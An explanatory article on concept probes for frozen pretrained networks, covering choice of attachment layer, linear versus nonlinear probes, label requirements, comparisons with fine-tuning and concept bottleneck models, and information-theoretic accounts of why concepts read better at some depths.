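# Where to attach concept probes in frozen pretrained networks, and how the choice of layer affects them

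## What is a concept probe, and what does it mean to attach one to a layer?

A concept probe is a small classifier that predicts a human-defined property of an input, the concept, from the internal activity of a neural network built for some other task. The concept may be a colour, a part, an object or, in text, a topic. For a network that sorts photographs of birds into species, the concept might be whether the picture shows a yellow belly. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network carries, and engineers use them to get a signal about a concept from a network whose outputs don't include it. Both must choose where in the network the probe takes its input, and the choice matters because a concept that is easy to predict from activity at one point can be nearly impossible to predict at another.

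### Layers, activations and freezing

An image classifier is roughly a chain of layers. The first layer does arithmetic on the pixels and passes the results to the second, and so on until the last layer outputs a score for each possible answer. Each layer consists of units that each produce one number for a given image. These numbers are the layer's activations, and they vary from image to image. The network's weights, often many millions of numbers, determine how each layer transforms its input. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay the same for every image. A layer's depth is its position between input and output.

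Freezing a network means no longer adjusting its weights. A probe attached to a frozen network takes readings from it without affecting it, which is why Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers. If the weights could change while the probe was being trained, training would change them to make the concept easier to read, and the final accuracy would describe the altered network instead of the original.

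### Attachment points

The attachment point is the layer, and the place within it, from which the probe takes its input. In a convolutional network, the older standard design for images, each layer slides small filters across its input and outputs a stack of grids, called channels, one per filter. Each cell of a grid records how strongly the filter responded at that spot. The convolutional part of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, ends with 2,048 channels on a 7-by-7 grid, or 100,352 activations. A probe can take all of them as one long list, or it can take a pooled feature vector, which averages each channel over the grid. The pooled vector has only 2,048 numbers, but it no longer shows where in the picture each filter responded. Some networks, such as VGGNet, end with dense layers, in which every unit takes input from every output of the previous layer, and a probe can attach to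 these too.

Transformers, the design behind current language models and many image models, split the input into tokens (pieces of words or patches of an image) and pass them through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward part, which transforms each token separately. Both parts add their output to a running sum called the residual stream, which the next block takes as input. A block therefore has at least three attachment points: the attention output, the feedforward output and the residual stream after both additions. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained probes at all three points in every block of three language models to detect relations between words, such as synonymy. The signal was weaker in the attention output than at the other two points. Probes can also be attached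 to individual heads, the parallel units that make up attention. One Llama 2 model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so probing every head separately takes 1,024 probes (*Activations as Features*, 2025). A transformer also produces a separate set of activations for every token, so the experimenter has to pick one token or average over all of them, as Diera and Scherp did.

There is no standard choice of where to attach probes across architectures. In *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) probed eight image classifiers and chose different locations for each family. In the VGGNets, they probed the output of the convolutional part and every hidden dense layer. In a MobileNetV2, they probed every fourth of its 17 residual layers, and in a vision transformer, only the attention and feedforward outputs of the last block. In the ResNets, they used only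 the last of four large blocks, because activations from the earlier blocks did not yet seem to capture the concepts.

### From labelled photographs to a tested probe

Let f be the frozen network, x an input image, and f_l(x) the activations at layer l. Let c be the concept label, 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The probe is a function g that predicts c from f_l(x). Training on pairs (f_l(x), c) adjusts only the parameters of g, to minimize the disagreement between its predictions and the labels. Because the weights of f stay fixed, one can run each image through f once, store the activations, and train g on them. The layers above l play no part, so Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, treat the layers up to the attachment point and the probe as a single model.

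De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues probed for the concept "yellow belly" in a ResNet50 that identifies bird species with about 86% accuracy, using a public collection of 11,788 photographs covering 200 species. The concept is relevant to the network's task, since every hooded warbler, for instance, has a yellow belly. The collection's labels marked 1,692 photographs as showing a yellow belly and 10,096 as not showing one, but when the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 30% of the positives were wrong. In their own labelling, they required the yellow belly to be visible, so a bird of a yellow-bellied species photographed from behind counts as a negative. This rule helps define the concept, because a probe learns what "yellow belly" means only from the labelled examples. The relabelled sample held 371 positives and 639 negatives.

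The experimenters next drew balanced sets of images, half with the concept and half without, because on the original labels a probe that always predicted "no" would have scored 86%. Most probes had 500 training images, or as close to that as the labels allowed, with a quarter set aside as validation data for decisions such as when to stop training. The experimenters then ran the images through the frozen ResNet50, recorded the activations at the chosen layer and trained the probe. They measured its accuracy on new images, 100 for the bird concepts, where guessing would score 50%. They repeated the whole procedure five times with different samples and averaged the results. Comparing layers requires this repetition because, with 100 test images, a probe that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of three percentage points, so a three-point gap between neighbouring layers in a single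 run is weak evidence that the layers differ.

The same steps apply to text, where the main danger is that positive and negative examples differ in more than the concept. One precaution, described in *What are They Thinking?* (2026), is to build both kinds of example from sentence templates written without any particular concept in mind. In any domain, the final score depends on more than the layer. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, points out that the score depends jointly on the probe, the network and the data used for each.

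### Three forms of probe

A linear probe multiplies each activation by its own weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. Its prediction is σ(w · f_l(x) + b), where w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A layer's activations for an image can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per unit. The probe divides this space with a flat boundary, with most of the images that show a yellow belly on one side and most of the rest on the other.

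*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector, which represents a concept as a direction in a layer's activations. To find the vector for "striped" at layer l, one trains a linear classifier to separate the layer's activations for photographs of striped things, the positive examples, from its activations for random photographs. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the positive examples. Kim and colleagues used a search engine to collect as few as 30 images for a concept.

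The vector can also measure how sensitive the network's output is to the concept. If h is the part of the network above layer l that computes the score for "zebra", then ∇h(f_l(x)) · v measures how fast the zebra score would rise if the activations moved slightly in the "striped" direction. The share of zebra photographs for which this rate is positive summarizes the effect across the class. Any set of images yields some vector, so Kim and colleagues typically repeated the training 500 times against different random photographs and discarded concepts whose share did not differ reliably from 0.5. The vector has one entry for each unit of layer l, so a vector for a concept such as "yellow belly" is defined only for a particular layer.

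There are cheaper ways to get a direction. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe a variant that simply averages the activations of the positive examples. A close relative subtracts the average of the negatives from the average of the positives. It can cost accuracy. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) compares several linear methods on an image model that recognises individual animals, with the animal's sex as one of the concepts. Two methods that optimise the boundary, logistic regression and a support vector machine, gave almost the same results at every layer. The difference of averages did clearly worse and peaked at an AUROC of 0.77. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

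The third form is a small nonlinear network. In de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, it has one hidden layer of ten units between the activations and the answer, which lets it respond to combinations, such as one activation being high while another is low. They also tested a mapping network, which has the same shape but adds a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. A search procedure goes through the layers and keeps only the units that help, so a mapping network can read from several layers at once.

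### How powerful should a probe be?

Researchers disagree about which of these forms to use, and the disagreement matters for choosing a layer. A weak probe may miss a concept that is present in a form it cannot express. A strong probe may learn to compute the concept from more basic information in the layer, in which case its success reveals little about the network.

According to Belinkov, Pimentel and colleagues argue that one should use the most complex probe available to measure how much a layer's activations reveal about a concept, because any limit on the probe can only lead to an underestimate. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones, in several languages. A linear probe's failure to find a concept is therefore weak evidence that the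 concept is absent.

If a probe had no limits, though, it could read a yellow belly straight from the pixels, and it would work equally well at every layer that had not destroyed the information. Something close to this happened in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026), where the concepts were quantities such as the volatility of a series. Nonlinear probes reached their ceiling at the first layer, because they could reconstruct the raw input and apply the formula themselves. Linear probes started there at about 30 to 42%, where guessing gives 25%, and gained between 3 and 35 percentage points after the feedforward part. A yellow belly would be harder to compute than a concept with an explicit formula, but a nonlinear probe could still do some of the computing itself.

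*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) subtracted from a model's activations everything that a linear function of a material's chemical composition could predict, then tested whether probes could still recover the average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. A linear probe explained none of the variation, as expected. Boosted decision trees, a strong nonlinear method, explained 68 to 95% of it by using nonlinear traces that the subtraction had left behind.

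How much the choice between a linear and a nonlinear probe matters in practice seems to depend on depth. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) probes for spatial relations ("left of", "above") in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In the early layers, a nonlinear probe extracted more than a linear one, but no more than it got from just a list of the sentence's words, so the early gain probably came from the probe's own computation. By the tenth layer, its advantage over the linear probe was gone. In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), which studies language models, the best nonlinear probe scored lower than the best linear one in eleven of twelve combinations of model and condition. One of the datasets had only 565 examples, so a larger probe may also have overfitted (memorised its training data).

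The evidence for nonlinear probes is stronger in image classifiers. In seven of the eight networks that de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues studied, the mapping network was significantly more accurate than every other probe at the largest training size. But part of that lead may come from selecting units from several layers rather than from being nonlinear.

Two proposals try to avoid choosing between extremes. *Pareto Probing* (2020) treats accuracy and complexity as separate goals and calls for reporting results over a range of probes, so that readers can see how much complexity each gain in accuracy required. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) looks for families of nonlinear probes whose results would stay the same if the network's activations were expressed in different coordinates. For comparing layers, a linear probe remains the safer choice because it adds little computation to what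 the network has already done. Control tasks, which train a probe on meaningless labels, also favor linear probes. Someone who only wants the most accurate detector, and makes no claim about the network, has less reason to avoid a stronger probe.

### What the choice of layer can change

The choice of layer most visibly affects a probe's accuracy, which is the effect most studies report. It also affects what we can conclude about the network. A probe that succeeds at layer l shows that the activations there are associated with the concept. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that this does not establish that the network uses the concept, or those activations, to reach its output. The most accurate layer also may not be the one that formed the concept. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) notes that because the residual stream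 is a running sum, high accuracy at one layer may reflect information that a much earlier layer wrote and later ones merely carried along. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) criticises the common practice of trying a range of layers and reporting the best because it confuses where a network stores a concept with where a probe recovers it most easily.

Third, the choice of layer affects the probe's size and the computation needed to train and use it. A linear probe on the last convolutional output of a ResNet50 has 100,353 parameters if it takes every activation and 2,049 if it takes the pooled vector. A probe halfway up the network can produce its output before the upper half has run, while one at the top needs nearly the whole network to run first. Anyone who does not know in advance which layer to use must also train and test a separate probe at each candidate.

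## Why attach a small probe to a trained network instead of training a concept detector from scratch?

A probe may need fewer labelled examples and fewer trainable parameters than a detector that starts from the pixels, because the frozen network has already turned the pixels into features that are closer to many concepts. A probe also provides evidence about the frozen network, which a detector trained from scratch does not. A yellow-belly detector trained from scratch could be right on every photograph, but this would show only that photographs contain enough information to recognise a yellow belly, not whether the bird classifier has picked up that information. Konz and colleagues define the purpose of a concept probe as detecting whether a hidden layer encodes the concept.

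Whether to use a probe or train a separate detector depends on the goal. Someone who only needs to detect yellow bellies reliably should use the most accurate method that is practical. If the goal is to study the bird classifier itself, another detector can't replace the probe, and a probe that fails is also a result. Linear probes suit this second purpose because, as *How to Probe* (2025) points out, they have little capacity of their own, so whatever they respond to must come largely from the network.

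### Mapping networks and the train images

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, introduced mapping networks and tested how much labelled data they save. They wanted to justify a classifier's outputs in terms of an ontology, a set of concepts and the logical rules that relate them. Their images came from the *Explainable Abstract Trains Dataset* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Krippahl and Leite, 2020), which contains 500,000 simplified synthetic pictures of trains, each 152 by 152 pixels. The trains differ in the number and size of their wagons, in their wheels and in the geometric figures inside each wagon. A wagon with at least one circle inside is a passenger car, and a wagon with other figures is a freight wagon. Rules define larger concepts from these. For example, a train with two passenger cars is a passenger train, and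 a train is "type B" if it is either a passenger train or a long freight train.

The researchers trained three convolutional networks, one for each of three train types, on 25,000 images each. All three reached about 99% accuracy. The training images were labeled only by whether the train was of the given type, with no labels for circles, freight or wagon length. They then froze the networks and tried to read 11 concepts from each, including "freight train", "empty train", "has a reinforced car" and "has an open-roof car".

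Each mapping network took as input all the activations entering or produced by the dense layers, about 10,500 numbers per image. The researchers used two versions, a single neuron (equivalent to a linear probe) and a network with three layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons. The larger version has about 105,000 parameters, nearly all in its first layer. For each concept, the researchers used 800 labelled images for training, 200 for validation and 1,000 for testing, and averaged the results over 20 repetitions.

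### Relevant concepts

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite expected the probes to work for concepts that are relevant to a network's task. Informally, a concept is relevant if there are circumstances in which knowing about it helps to settle the network's answer. The formal definition uses the ontology. Let R be its general rules, and let S be a set of simple facts about individual things, such as "i is a freight train" or "i is not an empty train". Concept C is relevant to concept D if one can find a set S, and an individual i, for which three conditions hold:

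- R and S together do not imply that i is a D.
- R and S, with the added fact that i is a C, do imply that i is a D.
- R and S, with that added fact, do not contradict each other.

The last condition is there because anything follows from a contradiction. A concept is relevant to a network if it is relevant to the concept the network outputs.

"Long train" is relevant to the type B network. If S contains only the fact that i is a freight train, i is not necessarily type B, since it might be short. Adding that i is a long train makes it a long freight train, which is type B, without contradiction. The researchers also counted "has a long wagon" as relevant to the type C network, where the absence of long wagons helps to qualify a train, so in practice relevance covers both presence and absence. "Has an open-roof car" is relevant to none of the three networks.

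The results mostly matched the prediction. The probes were typically most accurate for relevant concepts and least accurate for non-relevant ones, and they could not detect "has an open-roof car" from any of the networks. They detected "has a reinforced car" more accurately from the type A network, for which it is relevant, than from the other two.

A concept's relevance did not always predict how well probes could read it. "Has a long wagon" is relevant to type B, but it was harder to read from the type B network than other relevant concepts. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite attribute this to redundancy, since a network that already represents long trains and passenger trains gains little from also representing long wagons. "Long train" is not relevant to type C, but probes could read it from the type C network because most type C trains in the images were long. The human rules define which concepts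 are relevant, and a network may solve the task in another way.

### Probes against networks trained from scratch

To see whether the probes saved any effort, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite compared them with convolutional networks trained from scratch to detect the same concepts in the same images. The probes were usually more accurate, and their lead was largest when labels were few. The comparison covered the four relevant concepts that the probes had detected most accurately from each frozen network, twelve cases in all. With 800 training images, the probes' accuracy on these ranged from 93.7 to 99.5%. The researchers varied the number of labelled images up to about 1,000 and set aside a fifth for validation. They used the validation images to choose between two forms of probe and among 22 convolutional architectures, all similar to the frozen networks or simpler.

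This is good evidence that a trained network's activations can be a better starting point than pixels. It is weaker evidence that probes are better in general, because the selection of concepts favoured them. With enough labels, a detector trained from scratch would presumably beat the probes on "has an open-roof car", since the information is in the image and the probes could not get it from the activations. The label count also excludes the 25,000 labels used to train each frozen network. That is fair when the network already exists, as it normally does, but saving a few hundred labels would not justify training a new network on 25,000.

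Trying 22 architectures may have hurt the detectors trained from scratch, rather than helped them, when there were few labelled images. With 100 labelled images, only 20 are used to choose among the 22 candidates, so the choice depends a good deal on luck. A more serious gap in the comparison is that all of these detectors started from random weights. Few people who needed a detector today would start there. They would fine-tune a network already trained on a large image collection, which means continuing to train its weights on the new labels.

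### Fine-tuning as a stronger rival

Fine-tuning starts from the same pretrained network as probing, but also lets the network's layers adapt to the concept. Several studies compare the two methods directly. Hergenröther and Orvieto (2025), in *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models*, used six pretrained networks to recognise textures. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) covers varied image tasks with only 1,000 labelled examples. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, predicted attributes of birds and signs of arthritis in knee x-rays. Liang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes*, looked for abnormal kidneys in CT scans.

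| What was predicted | Measure | Linear probe on frozen network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 kinds of texture, six networks | accuracy | 67.5 to 77.1% | 73.0 to 79.6% |
| Varied image tasks, 1,000 labels | accuracy | 57.3% | 65.6% |
| 112 bird attributes | error rate | 9.3% | 3.4% |
| 10 signs of knee arthritis | root mean square error | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Abnormal kidney | AUROC | 0.605 | 0.840 |

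Fine-tuning outperformed the probe in every comparison, by 2 to 6 percentage points in the texture experiment, depending on the network. LoRA, a variant that freezes the original weights and trains small corrections to them, outperformed full fine-tuning in five of the six networks. The probe's remaining advantage was its small size. For one of the networks, Hergenröther and Orvieto count 48,175 trainable parameters for the probe, 740,911 for LoRA and 87.6 million for full fine-tuning.

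A poor attachment point could explain part of these gaps. Koh and colleagues probed only one fully connected layer for the birds, and a different layer might have done better. But they tried every block of the knee network, and Liang and colleagues tried five depths of the kidney network. The table gives the best layer in both cases, and a gap remained. The kidney figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the fine-tuned network also received an outline of the kidney and its lesions, and Liang and colleagues treat its score as an upper bound.

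The kidney study also includes networks trained from random weights, which reached an AUROC of only 0.540 even with an outline of the kidney as extra input. The frozen probe's 0.605 is slightly better but far below the fine-tuned network's score. This fits the train experiments, since a probe can beat a detector trained from scratch and still be a poor detector. Similarly, *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a review, recommends linear probes for quick comparisons of pretrained networks but expects specialised tasks, such as detecting rare diseases, to need some fine-tuning.

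All the probes in these comparisons were linear. The 2019 benchmark study included two networks pretrained with a tenth of the usual labels and a task that needs no labels. They were 1 to 2% behind a fully supervised network after fine-tuning but 4 to 5% behind when probed, and the study concluded that their features were useful but not linearly separable. A nonlinear mapping network might recover some of that difference, but none of these studies tested one. They also didn't test training with only a few dozen labels, where fine-tuning millions of weights is more likely to overfit.

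Fine-tuning also changes the network, so its results describe the altered network rather than the original, and studying the original is the other reason for probing. Anyone who still needs the original classifier must then run both networks, whereas probes for any number of concepts can share the original network's activations.

### How much labelled data a probe needs

Collecting labels is usually the most demanding part of probing, because every new concept needs its own. Sharkey and colleagues add that people can label only concepts they have thought of and defined precisely, so probing will not find a feature that nobody was looking for. For a long time there was little systematic evidence on how many labels are enough. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) uses learning theory to estimate the smallest training set that can reliably separate two competing results, such as the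 scores of two probes. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues studied the question experimentally in 2025, using eight image classifiers.

The classifiers covered six datasets: everyday objects, clothes, scenes, birds, traffic signs and the synthetic trains. They ranged from train classifiers with about 421,000 parameters to a vision transformer with 85.8 million. The researchers probed 10 or 11 concepts in each, using two linear probes, boosted decision trees, a small neural network and a mapping network. For relevant concepts, accuracy rose quickly and began to level off at around 200 training images. With 250 images, about 0.8% of the number used to train the original networks, accuracy averaged 97.3% of the highest value measured.

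The 97.3% is a share of the peak accuracy, and guessing already scores 50% on balanced data. If a probe peaks at 90%, 97.3% of that is 87.6%. The 2.4 points lost, out of the 40 it could gain over guessing, are still a small loss for such a small training set. Probes for non-relevant concepts needed more images and were significantly less accurate.

The researchers also trained a linear model to predict the concepts directly from pixels. It scored 52% on the train concepts, between 58 and 63% on objects, clothes, scenes and birds, and 84% on traffic signs. A linear model on pixels is a much weaker baseline than a convolutional network, but it gives a rough idea of how much the probes relied on the frozen networks' features. For the trains, they relied on them almost entirely. A probe has less to add for traffic signs, where concepts such as "blue" and "has a red ground" are visible in the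 raw colours. The study shows that probes need few labels, but it did not compare them with fine-tuned networks, so another method might be more accurate with the same labels.

Probes trained on a few hundred examples can still work well on a larger network, which produces more activations. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues built larger and smaller versions of the train and traffic-sign networks and kept those whose own accuracy stayed within 1.5% of the original. The largest versions improved the probes' accuracy by 1.8% on average. Shrinking the train networks lowered it by 3.9%, perhaps because a small network has to pack its information more tightly. The shrinking barely affected mapping networks, which the researchers suggest is because these probes can use units in several layers.

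They also tested whether a probe must be trained on images the network has not seen. A network's activations might look different on its own training images, and a probe trained on those images would then do worse on new ones. In the train and traffic-sign networks, accuracy stayed almost flat as the share of reused images rose from none to all, and the slight downward slope was not statistically significant. Where this holds, one can train a probe by adding concept labels to the network's training images, though the test images must still be new.

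Wrong labels did more damage. When the researchers flipped 20% of the training labels at random, accuracy fell by 9.3% in relative terms, and beyond 30% it dropped much faster. Training on the bird collection's original labels reduced accuracy more, by 13.1%, although only about 18% of those checked were wrong. Nearly all of these errors marked an attribute as present when it was not visible. Random errors partly cancel out, but errors in one direction teach the probe a different concept. With a few hundred labels per concept, checking them by hand is practical and probably a better use of time than collecting more.

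### When the frozen network lacks the concept

A probe can only recover information that the frozen network has kept. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied this in *What shapes feature representations?* using artificial images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. They trained networks to classify the images by one of these properties, then used linear probes on the upper layers to decode all three. Compared with probes on an untrained network, these probes decoded the trained property more accurately, unless accuracy was already at its maximum, and the other two less accurately, though still above chance. Training on a task therefore removes some of the information that the task does not require, which is consistent with the poor results for non-relevant concepts in the train networks.

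Networks sometimes represented relevant concepts poorly too. In another experiment, each of two properties perfectly predicted the right answer, but the networks represented one much better than the other, favouring colour over shape and shape over texture. In some layers, the other property was even harder to read than before training. The long wagons in the type B network look like a milder case of this. In a bird classifier, a yellow belly might likewise be hard to find if a yellow breast nearly always appears with it and is easier to detect.

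Hermann and Lampinen also show that a probe can succeed even when the network hasn't learned the concept. In a second set of images, each showing a large letter made up of small copies of another letter, linear probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained network could identify either letter more than 60% of the time, where guessing would score 4.3%. Even random filters pass on a lot of information about the image. Anyone claiming that a network learned a concept should therefore compare the probe's accuracy with that of the same probe on an untrained copy. Someone who just wants a detector can skip this comparison, because they don't need to know whether training produced the signal.

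More pretraining data does not necessarily help if the pretraining has little to do with the concept. In the kidney study, the best probe on a network pretrained without labels on 160,000 CT scans reached an AUROC of 0.556, hardly better than the 0.544 from random weights. The 0.605 result came from a network trained to outline organs and other structures in only about 9,200 abdominal scans.

The next step after a probe fails depends on the goal. Someone building a detector can try another layer or a stronger probe, then fine-tune the network, and train from scratch if no suitable pretrained network exists. For someone studying the network, the failure is tentative evidence that the concept is missing at that layer, and training a separate detector on the same labels can help confirm this. If that detector works, the labels and images are adequate, and the problem is in the activations or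 the probe.

### Concept bottleneck models

One can also build the concepts into the network from the start. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a fixed list of concepts from the input, then uses only those predictions to produce its answer. If p maps an image x to k concept scores and q maps the scores to an answer, the output is q(p(x)). Koh and colleagues convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to k units and training each unit to match one labelled concept. One can train p and q separately, train q on the outputs of a finished p, or train both together on a weighted sum of the concept and answer errors.

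The main gain from a bottleneck is that people can correct the model. If it predicts a bone spur that a radiologist can see is not there, the radiologist can change that score, and the model's answer will change too. On the knee x-rays, replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with their true values reduced the error in the severity grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. An ordinary probe doesn't allow this, because it is a side branch and changing its output has no effect on the frozen network. A bottleneck also gives the concepts their own layer, so there is no need to choose where to attach a probe.

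The effect on accuracy varies. On the knee x-rays, the jointly trained bottleneck model was slightly better than a standard network, with an error of 0.418 against 0.441, and a bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the data matched the standard network. On the birds, bottleneck models misidentified 19.9 to 24.3% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. They did better than the standard network when Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto backgrounds that no longer matched the species, with an error of about 48 to 50% against 63%.

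Training a bottleneck model requires someone to choose the concepts beforehand and supply labels for them across the training set. Koh and colleagues had 112 attributes for every bird photograph, although they simplified the work by giving all birds of a species the same labels. A probe needs a few hundred labels for one concept, and one can add another concept later without changing the network. Patronilo (2025), in *Justifying the Output of Neural Networks by Guiding the Training with Ontologies*, calls labelling a significant overhead for mapping networks too, and trains a two-part network whose first part has to identify the concepts without any concept labels. Other recent bottleneck models get their labels from vision-language models, according to *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on the subject.

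Knab and colleagues trace much of the lost accuracy to incomplete lists of concepts. Relevant information missing from the list is either lost at the bottleneck or encoded in the exact values of the concept scores. The second effect, called leakage, keeps accuracy up but makes the scores misleading. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) finds that the trained concepts do not seem to correspond to anything meaningful in the input. For example, if labels are the same for a whole species, a "yellow belly" unit could score well by recognising the species from its head. Training a unit on a concept therefore does not guarantee that it detects that concept, so bottleneck models need checking much as probes do.

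A concept bottleneck model also cannot be used to study an existing network, because it replaces that network. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) shows how to make concept corrections take effect in an ordinary pretrained network, using only a small set of images with concept labels, and how to fine-tune the network to respond better to them. On chest x-rays, the fine-tuned networks responded better to corrections than concept bottleneck models did. When a good network is already available, this weakens the case for training a new one with concepts built in, though fine-tuning also changes the network that one might have wanted to study.

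## Why does the same concept read better at one depth than at another?

A layer receives only what earlier layers pass on, so moving deeper into a network never adds information about the input. Yet probes often become more accurate with depth. On the synthetic train images, for example, probes on the classifiers' upper layers did far better than a linear model applied to the raw pixels.

Layers can hold the same concept in different forms, and a probe may be able to use only some of them. When Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes, they illustrated this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the numbers in an image file. The printout contains all the information needed to tell that there is a lion, but only the photograph would help a person who had to run away.

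### The data processing inequality

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a concept C takes the value c with probability p(c), its entropy is

H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where the sum runs over the possible values. A concept that is present in half of the images has an entropy of 1 bit. "Yellow belly" has about 0.59 bits under the bird collection's original labels, because only 14% of the photographs are positive and a guess of "no" is usually right. Let H(C|Z) be the average uncertainty about C that remains for someone who knows a layer's activations Z. The mutual information between the concept and the activations is the reduction in uncertainty:

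I(C; Z) = H(C) − H(C|Z).

Suppose that a network computes the activations Z₂ of one layer entirely from the activations Z₁ of the layer before. The data processing inequality then holds:

I(C; Z₂) ≤ I(C; Z₁).

This is because anyone who has Z₁ can compute Z₂ from it and then use any method of predicting C that works on Z₂. The two sides are equal if the step from Z₁ to Z₂ is reversible or destroys only details unrelated to C.

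A similar rule holds for accuracy. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove that for two classes, processing the input cannot make the best possible classifier more accurate. So when a probe does better at a deeper layer, the probe at the earlier layer must have been less accurate than the best possible classifier on that layer's activations.

### A two-bit example

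A very small network shows how this happens. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 (off) or 1 (on). The concept is "exactly one bit is on". The hidden layer has two units, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The network's task is to detect whether both bits are on, so it outputs only h₂.

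| x₁ | x₂ | Exactly one on? | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 2 | 1 |

At the input, the two bits determine the concept, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. A linear probe predicts "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. To get all four cases right, it would need b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 for the two negatives, and w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 for the two positives. Adding the first pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, but adding the second gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, a contradiction. A probe that predicts "yes" when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5 is wrong only when both bits are on, so the best linear probe scores 75%.

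At the hidden layer, h₁ − 2h₂ equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four cases, so a linear probe with a threshold of 0.5 scores 100%. The hidden layer no longer distinguishes (0, 1) from (1, 0), but the concept has the same value for both, so its mutual information with the layer is still 1 bit.

At the output, h₂ = 1 in a quarter of cases, and the concept is then always absent. In the other three quarters, h₂ = 0 and the concept is present two times out of three, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.918 ≈ 0.69 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.31 bits. The most accurate probe answers "yes" when h₂ = 0 and "no" when h₂ = 1, and it is right in 75% of all cases.

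The linear probe thus scores 75%, 100% and 75%, but the two low scores have different causes. The input contains all the information needed to identify the concept, but the classes are not linearly separable there, so a nonlinear probe would score 100%. By the output, the network has discarded some of that information, and no probe could score above 75%.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn the idea of an awkward arrangement into a quantity. They start from a predictive family V, which is the set of probes one is willing to use, such as all linear probes. Each probe f in V takes the activations z and assigns a probability f[z](c) to each possible value of the concept. The uncertainty that remains with the best probe in the family is

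H_V(C|Z) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[Z](C).

(Strictly, it is the lowest value that probes in V can approach.) H_V(C|∅) is the same quantity for probes that don't get the activations. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(Z → C) = H_V(C|∅) − H_V(C|Z).

If V contains every possible function, this equals the mutual information. For a smaller family it can be lower, and the data processing inequality no longer applies. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Decrypting the message adds no information about its topic but makes the topic far easier to predict for a reader who can't break the code. A network layer can increase the usable information about a concept in the same way.

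The following table applies the definition to the two-bit network, with logistic linear probes as the family V.

| | Input | Hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Usable information, linear probes (bits) | 0 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Best linear probe | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Best probe of any kind | 100% | 100% | 75% |

A linear probe can score 75% on the input even though the input has no usable information, because the definition of usable information takes the probe's confidence into account. A linear probe that gives "yes" a higher probability as more bits come on is most confident when both are on, which is where it is wrong. The penalty for this cancels the gain elsewhere, so the probe does best by giving a probability of 50% every time. Accuracy does not include this penalty. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual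 Information* (2023) gives a theoretical argument for comparing probes by cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability given to the right answer, instead of by accuracy. With a balanced concept, one minus the cross-entropy on test images estimates the usable information in bits.

Researchers have disagreed about which kind of information a probe should measure. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proposed mutual information, and so favoured the most accurate probe available. But they also pointed out that BERT, an early transformer language model, almost certainly produces different activations for every sentence, so its activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. They concluded that probing might not be well founded without a formal definition of how easy a property is to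 extract.

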